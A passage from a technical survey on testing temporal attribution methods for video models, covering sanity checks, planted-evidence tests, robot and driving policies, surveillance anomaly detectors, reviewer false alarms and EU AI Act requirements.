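Uchiyama and colleagues ran the random-weights test on video by randomising a 3D convolutional network layer by layer, starting from the output. Their moving-tube maps degraded, as they should. Sarpong and Commey stress that passing is only a minimum requirement, since a map can depend on the weights and still be uninformative. Failing isn't always conclusive either. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) points out that the original tests ignored the signs of the scores, and that the same method can pass or fail depending on the model and task.

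For temporal attribution, an analyst should compare the frame scores as well as the heatmaps before and after randomising, because a heatmap can change considerably while the scores still peak at the same frame. Clips of pure noise are also a useful test, and Trędowicz and colleagues used them to reveal a preference for early frames.

One control is a content-free ranking, which ignores the video. Price and Damen compared their Shapley ranking with removing frames from the centre outwards, from the edges inwards, at even intervals and at random. Others have ranked by distance from the centre of the picture, or put the last keyframe first. These controls matter because people tend to film the action in the middle of the picture and the clip, so a fixed ranking may do well. A tougher control is the attribution timeline averaged over the whole dataset. If it does as well as the clip's own scores,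 those scores reflect where evidence usually appears rather than where it appeared in this clip.

### Planting evidence at a known moment

The most direct test uses data in which the analyst knows where the evidence is. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* places circles, squares and triangles, some very small, on crowded backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* books. The shape alone determines the label, so a correct map should highlight it. But Jang and colleagues warn that adding evidence to the data doesn't guarantee that a model uses it.

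Video adds the difficulty of planting a movement that no single frame gives away. If every ball that rolls right starts at the left edge of the picture, its position in one frame can reveal its direction. *Detecting Temporal Concepts in Video Transformers via a No-False-Positives Test* (2026) avoids this in synthetic videos of a moving ball. It chooses the starting position independently of the movement and lets balls start outside the picture, so that every visible position is possible in every frame. The paper uses these videos to look for motion signals inside transformers, not to test attribution maps, but the same design would suit both:

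1. Add a small ball to 16-frame clips. It rolls left or right for four frames, at a random time and place, and the label is its direction.
2. Train the type of network that the audit concerns. Check that accuracy is high with the ball and about 50% without it.
3. Freeze the ball during its four frames. If accuracy doesn't fall to about 50%, something other than movement gives away the answer.
4. Count how often the highest-scoring frame falls within the four planted frames. A random choice would do so 25% of the time.
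5. Move the ball six frames later in each clip. The peak should move by six frames as well.

The fifth step catches a method that does well only because it favours certain positions. A good result applies to this network and this simple cue, but a deployed model that combines many cues may be harder to explain.

Li and colleagues tried another way of making altered clips familiar to the model. They used an attribution method to choose between 5% and 90% of the pixels in each UCF101 video, then trained a new network on only those pixels. Their own method clearly outperformed the others when they kept 5% or 10%. This test avoids unfamiliar input, but it evaluates a new network, and a region can contain enough information to teach that network a class even if the original network never used it. The shape of the region might also give away the label, because the attribution method used that label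 to choose it.

### Stability from one moment to the next

An operator watching a live explanation will distrust one that jumps about while nothing happens. Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, propose an index for this:

$$\text{ERI-T} = \frac{1}{1 + \bar{d}}$$

Here $\bar{d}$ is the average distance between consecutive explanations in the sequence. The index is 1 if the explanation never changes and approaches 0 as $\bar{d}$ grows.

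An attribution can easily be stable without explaining anything. Sengupta and colleagues note that a constant explanation scores a perfect 1 for stability. On Norwegian electricity data, their random attributions changed so little that they scored 0.99, while integrated gradients scored 0.51. In another test, a gradient method scored only 0.21, but the features it selected predicted the outcome well ($R^2 = 0.87$), while those selected by the constant explanation predicted nothing. The researchers call stability necessary but not sufficient. It is necessary only during quiet periods, because an explanation should change abruptly when something happens.

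None of those tests used video, but Price and Damen tested stability on video by swapping single frames for close neighbours, and found that the Shapley values changed little. For a sliding window, a better test checks whether the attribution stays on the same event as the event moves through the window. If a door opens in frame 10 of a 16-frame window, it opens in frame 9 once the window advances by one frame, and the attribution peak should move there too. A peak that stays at frame 10 looks stable on screen but no longer marks the door opening.

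### What a user study can add

Asking people whether an explanation looks convincing measures only its appeal. Wijayasingha cites an experiment in which participants strongly agreed with each other about which parts of a video were important to them. Their agreement is evidence about how people watch video, and it helps an auditor judge whether a model uses the same cues.

To test whether explanations work, a study should have people predict the model's behaviour. One group could see clips with the model's answers and attributions, while another sees only the clips and answers. Both groups then predict the model's answers for altered clips, such as one in which the hand lowers a flat lid instead of a plate. If the first group does no better, the attributions haven't helped them understand the model. Including some random attributions would show whether people can recognise a worthless explanation.

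### A checklist

The early checks need only a few runs of the model, and the later ones take more work. The comparison with annotations comes last, so that nobody rejects a faithful attribution map because it looks strange.

| Check | Sign of failure | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Keep only the top evidence | The label changes | The map has lost something the model needs |
| 2. Remove only the top evidence | The label stays | The clip repeats its evidence, or the map is wrong |
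| 3. Remove as much evidence elsewhere, in pieces of the same shape | The score falls just as far | The model is reacting to damage |
| 4. Compare masks of equal size | One method's lead disappears | The lead came from size |
| 5. Switch to another fill-in | The ranking changes | The scores depend on how the test removes evidence |
| 6. Remove supporting and opposing frames separately | Large opposite changes that vanish when removed together | The usual test hides important frames |
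| 7. Rank frames by position alone | The fixed ranking does as well | The map has little to do with this clip |
| 8. Slide the clip by a few frames | The peak keeps its place in the window | The method or the model favours a position |
| 9. Randomise the model's weights | The timeline hardly changes | The map describes the video, not the model |
| 10. Run a second attribution method | The two methods rank different frames first | The disputed frames need direct removal tests |
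| 11. Plant a movement at a known time | The model uses it, but the peak doesn't follow it | The method can't be trusted for timing |
| 12. Compare with human annotations | A map that passed the other checks points elsewhere | The model may be using a shortcut |

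## Overseeing robots and vehicles

Unlike a classifier, a policy (a model that chooses actions for a robot or vehicle) changes its own future input every time it acts. For example, when a car brakes, it changes what its camera records half a second later. Explaining one action therefore doesn't explain the outcome of the whole sequence of actions.

Suppose a car is travelling at 10 metres per second when a pedestrian steps out 30 metres ahead. The car needs 10 metres to stop, so it must start braking within 2 seconds. Its policy brakes after 2.5 seconds, and the car hits the pedestrian. An attribution map for the braking action might correctly highlight the pedestrian, but the collision was already unavoidable by then. The decisions that need explaining are the earlier ones to keep driving.

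An analyst can measure what an input does to the next action or what it does to the outcome:

$$\text{effect on action} = d\big(\pi(o_t), \pi(\tilde{o}_t)\big), \qquad \text{effect on outcome} = P(\text{success} \mid o_t) - P(\text{success} \mid \tilde{o}_t)$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $o_t$ is its input at time $t$, $\tilde{o}_t$ is an edited version of that input, and $d$ measures the distance between two actions. Measuring the effect on the action takes two forward passes. Measuring the effect on the outcome requires running the policy in its surroundings to the end of the task, usually many times. The two effects can differ widely. A robot arm that starts 2 cm too far left may correct itself at the next frame, while a slightly looser grip may make a plate fall ten seconds later.

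### Following a change to the end of the task

Kim and Park (2026), in *IMPACT-VLA*, measure effects on the outcome. They tested OpenVLA-OFT, a vision-language-action policy, on 30 tasks from LIBERO, a set of simulated jobs for a robot arm. The policy receives images from a fixed camera and a wrist camera, readings of the robot's own position, and a written instruction. It produces eight actions at a time and carries them out before taking new input. The method works as follows:

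1. Record one successful run and divide it into phases where the robot's actions change sharply. Move each boundary to the nearest point at which the policy takes new input. The tasks had three to six phases.
2. Treat each input in each phase as a separate part. Five phases and four inputs make 20 parts.
3. Restart the task from the same position with some parts replaced by an average image, an average reading or an empty instruction. The simulator supplies new observations throughout, so any mistake affects what the policy receives next.
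4. Record whether the robot completes the task, and estimate Shapley values from 128 random orders of adding the parts.

With 20 parts, one explanation takes 2,688 runs of the task, so the method is practical only in simulation.

In 25 of the 30 tasks, the most important input changed at least once between phases. On the tasks that vary the goal, the instruction mattered most early on, and the wrist camera and position readings gained importance later.

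Kim and Park then replaced the one to five highest-ranked parts, or kept only those parts, and reran each task. The table shows the area under the resulting curve. Higher is better in both columns, unlike with deletion AUC in earlier sections, because the removal column measures lost success.

| How the parts were ranked | Success lost when top parts are removed | Success regained when only top parts are kept |
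|---|---|---|
| Shapley values for task success | 0.810 | 0.104 |
| Shapley values within each phase | 0.796 | 0.082 |
| Leave-one-out for task success | 0.780 | 0.017 |
| Immediate change in the action | 0.670 | 0.030 |
| Random | 0.278 | 0.005 |

Ranking by task success clearly beat ranking by the immediate change in the action. Most of that advantage seems to come from following the task to its end, because leave-one-out did about as well as Shapley values in the removal test. An auditor with limited computing time can start with leave-one-out, scored by task success. The test used the same average-image replacement as the method, which may favour the method, but the rankings were similar with grey, blurred and noisy replacements (correlations of 0.73 to 0.82).

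OpenVLA-OFT chooses actions using only its current inputs. Explaining a single action could therefore never attribute it to an earlier moment, even though an early camera view may have determined where the arm and the objects ended up.

The reruns also show that later inputs can compensate for earlier losses. Among 1,046 pairs of parts whose joint effect was smaller than the sum of their separate effects, the later part's contribution to success rose from 0.025 to 0.082 when the earlier one was missing. The direction of that change follows from how Kim and Park selected the pairs, but 38 of the pairs still showed the effect on average in fresh runs. In 62.5% of the follow-up cases in this group, the later input helped the task succeed even though the arm didn't return to its original path, so judging recovery by the path alone would miss those cases.

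The evidence comes from one policy in one simulator. Each analysis starts from a successful run, so it shows what success depended on but not why a particular attempt failed.

### Explaining one decision at a time

In *Do Navigation VLA Models Ground What They Are Told?* (November 2026), Sun, Xing and colleagues audited single decisions by eight navigation policies, which follow instructions such as "turn left at the piano". Each of the 7,228 test cases contains the current view, four earlier views, the outline of one named landmark wherever it is visible, and the correct next actions. Six of the policies use the earlier views, and two use only the current one.

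The team computed attribution maps from attention, from gradients and from the product of the two. A map passed if the landmark's outline held more attribution than about 95% of same-shaped areas elsewhere in the picture. A map unrelated to the landmark should pass about 5% of the time, but the actual pass rates ranged from 11.4% to 65.4%. For one policy, StreamVLN, the gradient map passed in 38.9% of cases for the current view and 55.4% for the four earlier views.

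Only two of 60 combinations of policy, method and views showed a reliable positive link between the map landing on the landmark and the policy choosing a correct action. Both used StreamVLN with gradients, and the map landed on the landmark 4.6 and 4.1 percentage points more often when the action was correct. In 32 of the 60 combinations, the map landed there less often when the action was correct.

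This doesn't show that the maps were wrong. If the route continues down a corridor, a policy can choose correctly without using the piano, and a faithful map shouldn't highlight it. A map may also highlight the piano because it is large and conspicuous, regardless of the instruction. A shifted outline is a weak control for this because it may cover bare wall. An outline around another object would be a better control.

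Sun and colleagues also painted over the landmark with an average colour and compared the effect with painting over the same shape elsewhere. Painting over the landmark had a reliably larger effect in only 6 of 23 configurations, although painting over whole views changed the output in all 23. A small effect doesn't prove that the policy ignored the landmark, because the paint leaves the silhouette visible and the policy could still recognise it.

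When a map attributes more of a decision to a landmark, removing that landmark should have a larger effect, but the correlation between attribution and effect had a median of only 0.047 and never exceeded 0.182. Noise in the individual cases lowers these figures, but an auditor still can't use such a map to predict which edits will change a navigation decision.

Direct intervention on single actions has had more success in manipulation. *ActGaze* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) masked camera views and blurred small regions, measured how much worse the policy then predicted an expert's action, and used the results to train the policy's attention. On four precision tasks, such as plugging in a connector, the attention's alignment with hand-marked regions rose from 16.3% to 35.7%, and the average success rate from 77.0% to 91.5%. The interventions had evidently found regions that mattered.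 After such training, though, attention on the right region partly reflects the training target, so it is weaker evidence of what the policy uses.

### Attention that moves as the task advances

In *VLA-Trace*, Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) tracked the attention of two policies, OpenVLA and $\pi_{0.5}$, during longer two-step tasks, splitting each run in half. In the task "turn on the stove and put the moka pot on it", attention moved from the stove in the first half to the pot in the second.

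The robot's arm moves in the same order, so attention that only followed the gripper would produce a similar shift. The averages across tasks can't distinguish between these explanations because they count the robot as a correct target. By that measure, OpenVLA's most attended patch was on target 92% of the time in the first half and 94% in the second, compared with 62% and 63% for $\pi_{0.5}$.

Shi and colleagues tested what the policies relied on by hiding parts of the picture throughout each run. Painting the target objects in the background colour lowered $\pi_{0.5}$'s success rate by 76 points on average, so the policy depended on them. The choice of fill-in had a large effect, as it does with clips. Painting the gripper in the background colour lowered the success rate by 53 points, but covering it in black lowered it by only 7, probably because the black shape still showed where the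 gripper was.

The instruction had a less consistent influence. Changing "moka pot" to "frypan" lowered the success rate from 75% to 30%, while changing "white mug" to "red mug" in another task raised it from 75% to 100%. Shi and colleagues conclude that the policies often continue with the original task when the instruction describes a different one. A policy that attends to the moka pot at the right time may therefore be following a routine learned for that scene rather than understanding the instruction.

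### When a policy copies its own past

Imitation learning trains a policy to reproduce an expert's actions. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a policy trained on video that includes a car's dashboard. A dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes, and the policy learns to brake when the light is on. It predicts the expert's actions well but drives badly, because the light it relies on comes on only after braking has begun.

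Earlier frames create the same problem because they show what the driver was just doing. De Haan and colleagues cite an experiment in the video game Grand Theft Auto V that compared policies with and without a record of the car's past positions. The policy with the record predicted unseen expert actions better, but it drove 54% as far and had nearly twice as many collisions (6.5 versus 3.4).

Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, call a policy's tendency to repeat the previous action the copycat problem. When a driver waits at a red light and then sets off, copying the previous action is right at every moment except when the light turns green. A policy that only copied would score almost perfectly on recorded data but would never set off.

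Wen and colleagues tested for copying by predicting each action from the nine before it. The imitating policy's actions were more predictable than the expert's in all six simulated control tasks. In the humanoid task, the prediction error was nearly 40 times smaller for the policy than for the expert. The policies received only two successive observations as input, but they could infer the previous action from these.

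Later work has found several partial remedies. In *BPP*, Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robots to enter a seven-digit code, which requires remembering how many buttons they have pressed. Training the policy to predict 50 actions at a time instead of 10 made its internal count more reliable on its own runs. Explicitly training it to track the count made the count less reliable, and its success rate fell from 55.5% to 19.0%. The researchers argue that expert demonstrations cover too few of the histories that a robot creates through its own mistakes. They therefore give the policy only a few key frames, such as those showing a button press. This also simplifies attribution, because no other past frame can influence the action.

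The problem remains open. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) reviews its known forms and notes that nobody has shown that a fix for one form works on another.

### Would temporal attribution reveal the copying?

To identify a copycat model, the analyst should look at the moments when the right action changes. Copying the previous action and responding to the traffic light lead to the same action nearly all the time, so averaging over a whole drive hides the difference. Credit for earlier frames isn't enough evidence of copying, because a good driving model also needs those frames to judge the speed of other cars.

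Suppose the light has just turned green and the policy still brakes. The analyst can keep the current frame and replace the earlier ones with frames from a car moving through the same junction. If the policy now accelerates, the car's past motion was causing it to brake. Freezing the video by repeating one frame is a poor fill-in for this test because it makes the car look stationary, and a policy that copies its past actions would treat that as a sign that it had been braking.

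Some harmful effects of visual history don't depend on what the frames show. *MOON* (2026) examined four navigation policies in a simulator. Clearing a robot's visual history when it had just strayed more than 2 metres from its route raised the success rate from 13.7% to 28.6%, but clearing it on the correct route lowered the rate from 76.0% to 48.3%. At the point of straying, after a forward step, the policies continued without turning in 48% of cases with their history and 11% without it. An expert would have done so in 2% of cases.

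Ten or more steps after the robot left its route, the policies succeeded 13.1% of the time with their full history and 26.3% with no history. Removing only the frames recorded since the robot left the route raised success by 3.2 points, and replacing the entire history with one from another scene raised it by 0.7 points. Filling the history with copies of the current frame also left most of the 13.2-point gap.

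A removal method that replaces one frame at a time, keeping the history at full length, could therefore give every past frame a score near zero even though the history as a whole halves the robot's chance of recovery. To detect this, the analyst has to use a policy that accepts shorter histories and shorten or clear the history, both when the robot is doing well and after it has made a mistake.

When a task depends on particular past events, temporal attribution can work well. In *SimpleMemVLA*, Yin, Xu and colleagues (2026) edited the stored video of a robot policy while keeping its current view and position fixed. In a counting task, masking one completed pick-and-place changed the policy's stated progress from "the fourth time" to "the third time", and the robot made an extra pick. Masking a stretch without such an event changed nothing. In another task, the stored video showed a red block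 going under a cover. When they replaced that moment with video of the block going under a different cover, the policy chose the cover in the replacement.

These examples are convincing because the matched controls showed that editing the video didn't by itself disturb the policy. The policy also writes a sentence describing its current step, which an overseer could read. But in further tests, its behaviour followed the internal states behind the sentence rather than the words, so the sentence doesn't fully explain the action.

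### Investigating a failure on the road

*Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024) discusses the "Molly problem", in which a self-driving car hits a pedestrian and nobody sees it happen. Investigators would need to know what the car did before the collision, whether it recognised that it had hit someone, and whether it called for help. Another review, *Advancing Explainable Autonomous Vehicle Systems* (2024), concluded that researchers had not studied explanations for critical situations enough.

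More recent work offers tools that could help, but does not trace a real crash to the moments that led to it. *Driving the Wrong Way* (2026) breaks a driving model's internal activity into separate features and scores how each one affects the chosen path. A feature can be highly active and still have little influence on the decision, so detecting a car ahead doesn't prove that the model took it into account. In one scene, different features responded to that car at two points in time, which suggests that the approach could be extended to identify which moments influence a decision.

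*CorrectAD* (2025) diagnoses a failed drive by showing another AI model the video and the planned path, then asking it whether the foreground, the background or the weather caused the collision. The answers may provide useful categories for collecting new training data, but this isn't attribution because it never tests what the driving model relied on.

For the pedestrian example, an investigator could rebuild the scene in a simulator and make the car brake at a later moment in each run. Braking at 2 seconds just avoids the collision, so the decisions before then need explaining. The target score should be the policy's preference for continuing over braking. If the pedestrian gets little credit at 1 second but a lot at 2.5 seconds, the policy probably responded too late.

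The cause may also lie before the pedestrian appeared. At 7 metres per second, the same car needs about 5 metres to stop, so braking at 2.5 seconds would have been early enough. The investigator should also explain why the car was travelling at 10 metres per second, perhaps by testing an earlier frame that shows a speed sign. The finding depends on an assumption about what the real pedestrian would have done if the car had approached more slowly, which a rebuilt scene can't establish.

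### Before deployment, during operation and after an incident

Before deployment, an overseer can run the policy thousands of times, so this is the best time to learn what it relies on. Closed-loop leave-one-out, which removes one input at a time while the policy is in control, shows which inputs task success depends on and in which phase. The tests should include runs in which the robot has already made a mistake, because access to past inputs can help the policy on the correct route but prevent it from recovering from a wrong one. Recorded expert data can't replace these runs, since a policy that just repeats its previous actions does well on that data.

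During operation, there is usually only time to explain single actions. For instance, hiding each camera in turn can show that the next action depends on the wrist view, but not whether that action will lead to failure. A direct warning may be more useful. *MOON* adds a module that predicts when a robot has left its route, then clears the robot's history and switches to a recovery policy. This raised success rates by 5.2 and 6.0 points on two benchmarks, while triggering the same response at random times lowered success. *Can Attribution Predict Planning Errors?* (2026) investigates whether statistics computed from attribution maps can predict driving errors and collisions, though even a reliable warning of this kind would not identify the cause.

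After an incident, investigators can use a replay log to rerun each decision on the inputs the policy received. They can then change a frame and see whether the policy would have acted differently. They can't tell from the log alone whether the outcome would also have changed, because it doesn't contain how the rest of the scene would have unfolded.

A dangerous policy can produce a clean map at any of these stages. The map may highlight the pedestrian when it is too late to stop, or the moka pot when the instruction specified the frying pan. Maps also cover only the situations that someone has tested. A policy that attends to the traffic light on every recorded drive may still fail to set off again the first time it stops somewhere no expert ever stopped.

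## Overseeing video surveillance

Many video surveillance systems only record footage or show it to human operators. Others add a detector that scores the footage and raises alarms, and a human reviewer decides how to respond to each alarm. The reviewer needs to know whether the detector reacted to something that deserves attention.

### One alarm, from camera to reviewer

Suppose a camera covers a station car park at night. A man in a hooded jacket walks along a row of cars to his own, pulls at the door handle and stands there because the battery in his key has died. The alarm score rises from 0.2 to 0.7, past the threshold of 0.6, and a reviewer receives a ten-second clip.

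| Point in the process | Question | How to answer it |
|---|---|---|
| The score crosses the threshold | Which seconds raised it? | Attribute the change between two successive scores |
| The reviewer opens the clip | Which person or object raised it? | Hide each tracked person or object in turn |
| The reviewer doubts the alarm | Was it the act, or the place, clothing or camera angle? | Change one of these and keep the rest |
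| The man complains | What did the alarm contribute to the decision to stop him? | Replay the saved frames and read the reviewer's notes |

A heatmap can't settle whether the act or the clothing mattered, because the man's hand and his jacket are in nearly the same place at the same time. An analyst can edit the clip instead and rerun the detector. The scores might be:

| Clip | Alarm score |
|---|---|
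| Original | 0.70 |
| The man walks past without touching the car | 0.65 |
| Same act, plain coat | 0.35 |
| Same act, a different hooded jacket | 0.68 |

Here the hood matters far more than the door handle. The control in the last row shows that editing a jacket doesn't in itself lower the score. Camera angle is harder to edit, so testing it takes a second camera or staged footage. Vasu and colleagues note that models relying on motion are vulnerable to changes in viewpoint and frame rate. Their separate appearance and motion masks can suggest which edits to try.

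### How a detector scores a moment

Marking the exact moments of thousands of incidents takes too much work, so most anomaly detectors learn from whole videos labelled "anomalous" or "normal". The best-known collection, UCF-Crime, consists of real security footage. A typical detector cuts each video into snippets of, say, 16 frames. A frozen network turns each snippet into a list of features, and a small trained network turns the features into a score between 0 and 1. For an anomalous video $A$ and a normal video $N$, a basic training loss is

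$$L = \max\Big(0,\; 1 - \max_{i \in A} s_i + \max_{j \in N} s_j\Big)$$

where $s_i$ is the score of snippet $i$. If the top snippet scores 0.6 in the anomalous video and 0.4 in the normal one, the loss is 0.8, and training raises the 0.6 and lowers the 0.4. Nothing in the loss checks that the snippet scoring 0.6 shows the crime. If it shows an empty shop counter, and counters are common in robbery videos, the detector learns to react to counters.

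A high score at a given moment still needs explaining, because it doesn't identify the content that raised it. It may not even show when the evidence appeared, since many detectors mix information from neighbouring snippets before scoring each one.

The design makes it fast to attribute a decision to whole snippets, because an analyst who has saved the snippet features can remove a snippet and rerun only the small network. At 30 frames a second, a 16-frame snippet lasts about half a second. To attribute the decision to a person or cue within the snippet, however, the analyst has to edit the frames and run the feature network again.

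### What else moves the score

The standard benchmark measure, pooled AUC, is the chance that a detector scores a random anomalous frame higher than a random normal frame from anywhere in the test set. Guessing gives 50%. A detector can score well by recognising which kind of video a frame comes from. In *Auditing Frame-Level AUC in Weakly Supervised Video Anomaly Detection*, Abdulaziz and Bondarev (2026) also computed the AUC within each video, comparing only frames from the same recording.

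| Detector | Pooled AUC | Within-video AUC |
|---|---|---|
| GS-MoE | 91.6% | 86.8% |
| DSANet | 89.4% | 69.8% |
| VadCLIP | 87.8% | 67.6% |
| UR-DMU | 87.0% | 74.1% |

In an average video that contains an incident, DSANet gets about three in ten of these comparisons wrong. A reviewer who relies on its peak score to find when something happened will often look at the wrong moment.

Abdulaziz and Bondarev then examined normal footage alone, where an anomaly can't account for any difference in score. They sorted UCF-Crime videos by twelve scene factors and computed, for each factor,

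$$b = \Pr(\bar{s}_{+} > \bar{s}_{-}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(\bar{s}_{+} = \bar{s}_{-})$$

where $\bar{s}_{+}$ and $\bar{s}_{-}$ are the average scores of random videos from the factor's two groups. A value of 0.5 means that the factor makes no difference. Depending on the detector, $b$ ranged from 0.17 to 0.47 for colour encoding and from 0.56 to 0.71 for resolution. At 0.17, videos from one colour group outscore those from the other 83% of the time. Type of location, crowding and the amount of simultaneous activity also shifted most detectors' scores, though by less. The camera's field of view made almost no difference.

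These are associations. The audit included the training videos and the normal stretches of anomalous ones, so a detector may have given some videos high scores because it had memorized them. A minimal detector trained on the same features showed a similar pattern, which suggests that much of the bias comes from the features.

Abdulaziz and Bondarev found that the bias mostly cancels out in the benchmark, because it shifts anomalous and normal frames alike. But with a fixed alarm threshold, a camera whose footage always scores 0.1 higher will raise more false alarms about the people who walk past it. *Localizing to Debias* (2026) warns that detectors may associate anomalies with a location or with ethnic attributes, which would make their decisions unfair to some groups. *Structured Evidence Selection for Weakly Supervised Video Anomaly Detection* (2026) tries to reduce such bias inside the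 detector by selecting evidence with separate queries about the scene and the action.

### Captions and what the score depends on

Some systems attach a written description to each alarm. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (D'Amicantonio and Bondarev, 2026) gives an example in which Holmes-VAU, which scores and describes videos, received a robbery video and an instruction to ignore one person. The description changed but still mentioned that person, and the score barely changed. Separate branches of the system produce the description and the score, so a sensible description is no evidence that the score has a sound basis.

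D'Amicantonio and Bondarev audited seven detectors by editing their input features instead:

1. One model predicts a graph for each video, linking agents to actions and actions to outcomes (police officers, an arrest, a restrained suspect).
2. A second model partly scrambles the video's features and rebuilds them, guided by the graph with some of its nodes missing.
3. The unchanged detector scores the rebuilt features, and the drop in AUC measures how much it depended on the missing nodes.

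In tests on UCF-Crime with features from CLIP, an image-and-text network, removing every chain that led to an outcome lowered the AUC of six detectors by 4.2 to 6.8 points. Removing the same number of random nodes altered the features about as much but changed the AUC by only −1.1 to +1.5 points. The detectors apparently respond to the agents, actions and outcomes in those chains.

That conclusion depends on how the team trained the graph model. The training objective pushed graphs without their outcome chains away from complete graphs, and it used labels marking which videos are anomalous. When the team trained the model without this objective, outcome chains mattered no more than random nodes, so some of the contrast may come from the audit's own training. The method also can't measure reliance on the background, because the same training made the graph model insensitive to background nodes.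 And because the method describes a detector's behaviour over a whole dataset, the reviewer in the car park case can't use it to find out why this alarm went off.

### Choosing frames that explain an event

A reviewer often needs more than the highest-scoring seconds. *Learning Temporal Evidence Selection for Video Anomaly Understanding* (Park, Kim and Kim, 2026) describes a video in which a vehicle explodes during a gunfight. Samplers guided by anomaly scores chose frames around the explosion, and a language model given those frames called the event a car accident. Given frames of the gunfight from before and around the explosion, it recognised a shooting. In a riot video, quieter frames of police lines and barricades led to a description of civil unrest instead of general violence.

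Their sampler chooses up to 12 of 64 evenly spaced frames. Nobody tells it which frames are useful. It learns from how well the language model reproduces a reference description. The instruction to describe the anomaly gives no hint of what to look for, so the sampler also receives a list of objects that another network has recognised in the video. Park and colleagues tested it on HIVAU-70K, a collection of anomalous videos with descriptions:

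| How the frames were chosen | BLEU | CIDEr | METEOR | ROUGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spaced | 0.946 | 0.840 | 0.203 | 0.374 |
| By anomaly score | 0.914 | 0.854 | 0.201 | 0.374 |
| By anomaly score and change over time | 0.985 | 0.858 | 0.199 | 0.369 |
| Learned sampler with object list | 1.148 | 0.933 | 0.203 | 0.378 |

All four measures compare the wording with reference descriptions. (BLEU is a sum of four scores here, so it can exceed 1.) The learned sampler clearly beats choosing by anomaly score on CIDEr and on BLEU, where its lead is 0.234 (95% confidence interval 0.176 to 0.286). On METEOR and ROUGE, the intervals for its lead include zero. The learned sampler also had an advantage in this comparison, because Park and colleagues trained it together with its language model but swapped the fixed rules into a finished model at test time.

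Scores based on overlap with a reference can also fail to reflect a real improvement. In a third video, only the learned sampler caught the moment when a gun fired. The reference describes the person's shot only as a possibility, so recognising it might not raise the score.

The frames that help a model describe an event may not be the frames the detector relied on. In the gunfight video, the anomaly score was highest around the explosion. If that score had triggered an alarm, a strip of gunfight frames would show the reviewer more clearly what happened but could mislead them about why the alarm went off. They might conclude that the detector recognises armed people when it only recognises fire. An alarm screen should therefore show two strips, one with the frames whose removal lowers the score and one with frames chosen for context.

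A model can even describe an event well while tracking the wrong object. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *TAU-Bench*, using 1,118 videos in which they had outlined, frame by frame, the person or object responsible for each anomaly. In one video, a black car hits a fuel pump. Sa2VA, a 14-billion-parameter model, described the event plausibly but tracked a different vehicle.

Six models that can draw outlines first described the anomaly and then outlined what they had described. The best model scored 51.9 out of 100 for outline accuracy. When the models were given the correct description, scores rose by an average of 11.8 points, and the highest score was 55.8. Poor descriptions therefore caused some of the errors, but the models often failed to follow the right object even with a correct description.

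Models were much better at detecting that something was wrong, with recall between 89% and 98%. But recall ignores false alarms, so a model that called every video anomalous would score 100%. Only 177 of the videos come from the benchmark's two fixed-camera sources, so the figures may not apply to ordinary surveillance. TAU-Bench also tests whether a model can find the responsible object, but finding it doesn't show that the object drove the model's answer.

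### Do highlights help reviewers?

A reviewer's main task is to reject false alarms. *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability* (2026) tested detectors built on off-the-shelf features, with the threshold set low enough to catch 90% of anomalous frames. The median was 26,406 false alarms an hour when the training and test footage came from the same dataset, and 32,456 when they came from different ones. Each frame counts as a separate alarm, at 10 frames a second, so the lower figure is 73% of all frames. A real system would merge neighbouring frames into one alarm, but a reviewer still couldn't cope with a camera that is in alarm most of the time.

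Highlighted clips might help reviewers dismiss these alarms faster, or might lead reviewers to believe more of them. There is little direct evidence either way. The closest studies concern face matching, cattle monitoring and attacks on drones, and none of them tests heatmaps on surveillance footage of people.

In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026), untrained people checked matches proposed by face recognition algorithms. At the strictest setting, they caught about 80% of the false matches, with a sensitivity ($d'$) of about 1, where 0 means guessing. Under that measure's usual assumptions, they would also have rejected roughly 44% of the correct matches. The algorithms made fewer errors at stricter settings, but the remaining errors were harder for people to spot. The study also reports that detection fell by more than half at the strictest setting. This can't refer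 to the same rate as the 80%, so the size of the effect is less clear than its direction.

*Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026) offers a way to measure excessive trust by recording what operators decide before and after they see an explanation. One measure is the share of operators' correct initial decisions that they keep when the AI is wrong. If reviewers correctly dismiss 40 false alarms from the plain clips, then confirm 10 of them after seeing the highlights, the share is 75%. A second measure covers cases in which good advice from the AI corrects an operator's mistake.

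The cattle study, *Video Surveillance System Incorporating Expert Decision-making Process* (2023), used monitoring video to compare a system that shows its intermediate findings about signs of calving with one that gives only a prediction. Five of six participants preferred to see the findings, but inaccurate findings could interfere with their judgement and make them distrust the system. Six people's preferences can't establish whether explanations improve decisions.

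A proper trial would have reviewers judge surveillance alarms with and without highlights. Most of the alarms should be false, as they are in practice, because if half were real, trusting the system would look safer than it is.

### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, places its main duties on high-risk systems, which Annex III lists by use. The list includes remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance by comparing their faces or other features with a database), several police uses, and systems that evaluate workers' behaviour. A detector that flags unusual behaviour in a car park without identifying or profiling anyone may fall outside the list. Most of the duties below would then not apply to it, though data protection law still would.

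The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026, partly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The rules for Annex III systems now apply from 2 December 2027, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act*. The law firm Cuatrecasas, in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, says this date covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which contain the duties on logging, oversight and use. The amending text, reprinted in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), does not change Articles 12, 14 or 26.

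| Rule | What it requires | Applies from | Does a frame attribution satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 5, real-time identification | Police may not identify people remotely in public spaces in real time, except for listed purposes such as finding a missing person, and normally with prior authorisation | 2 February 2025 | No |
| Article 12, logging | The system records events automatically. For remote biometric identification, the log includes the time, the database, the matched input and the people who verified the result | 2 December 2027 | No, but a trustworthy attribution needs such records |
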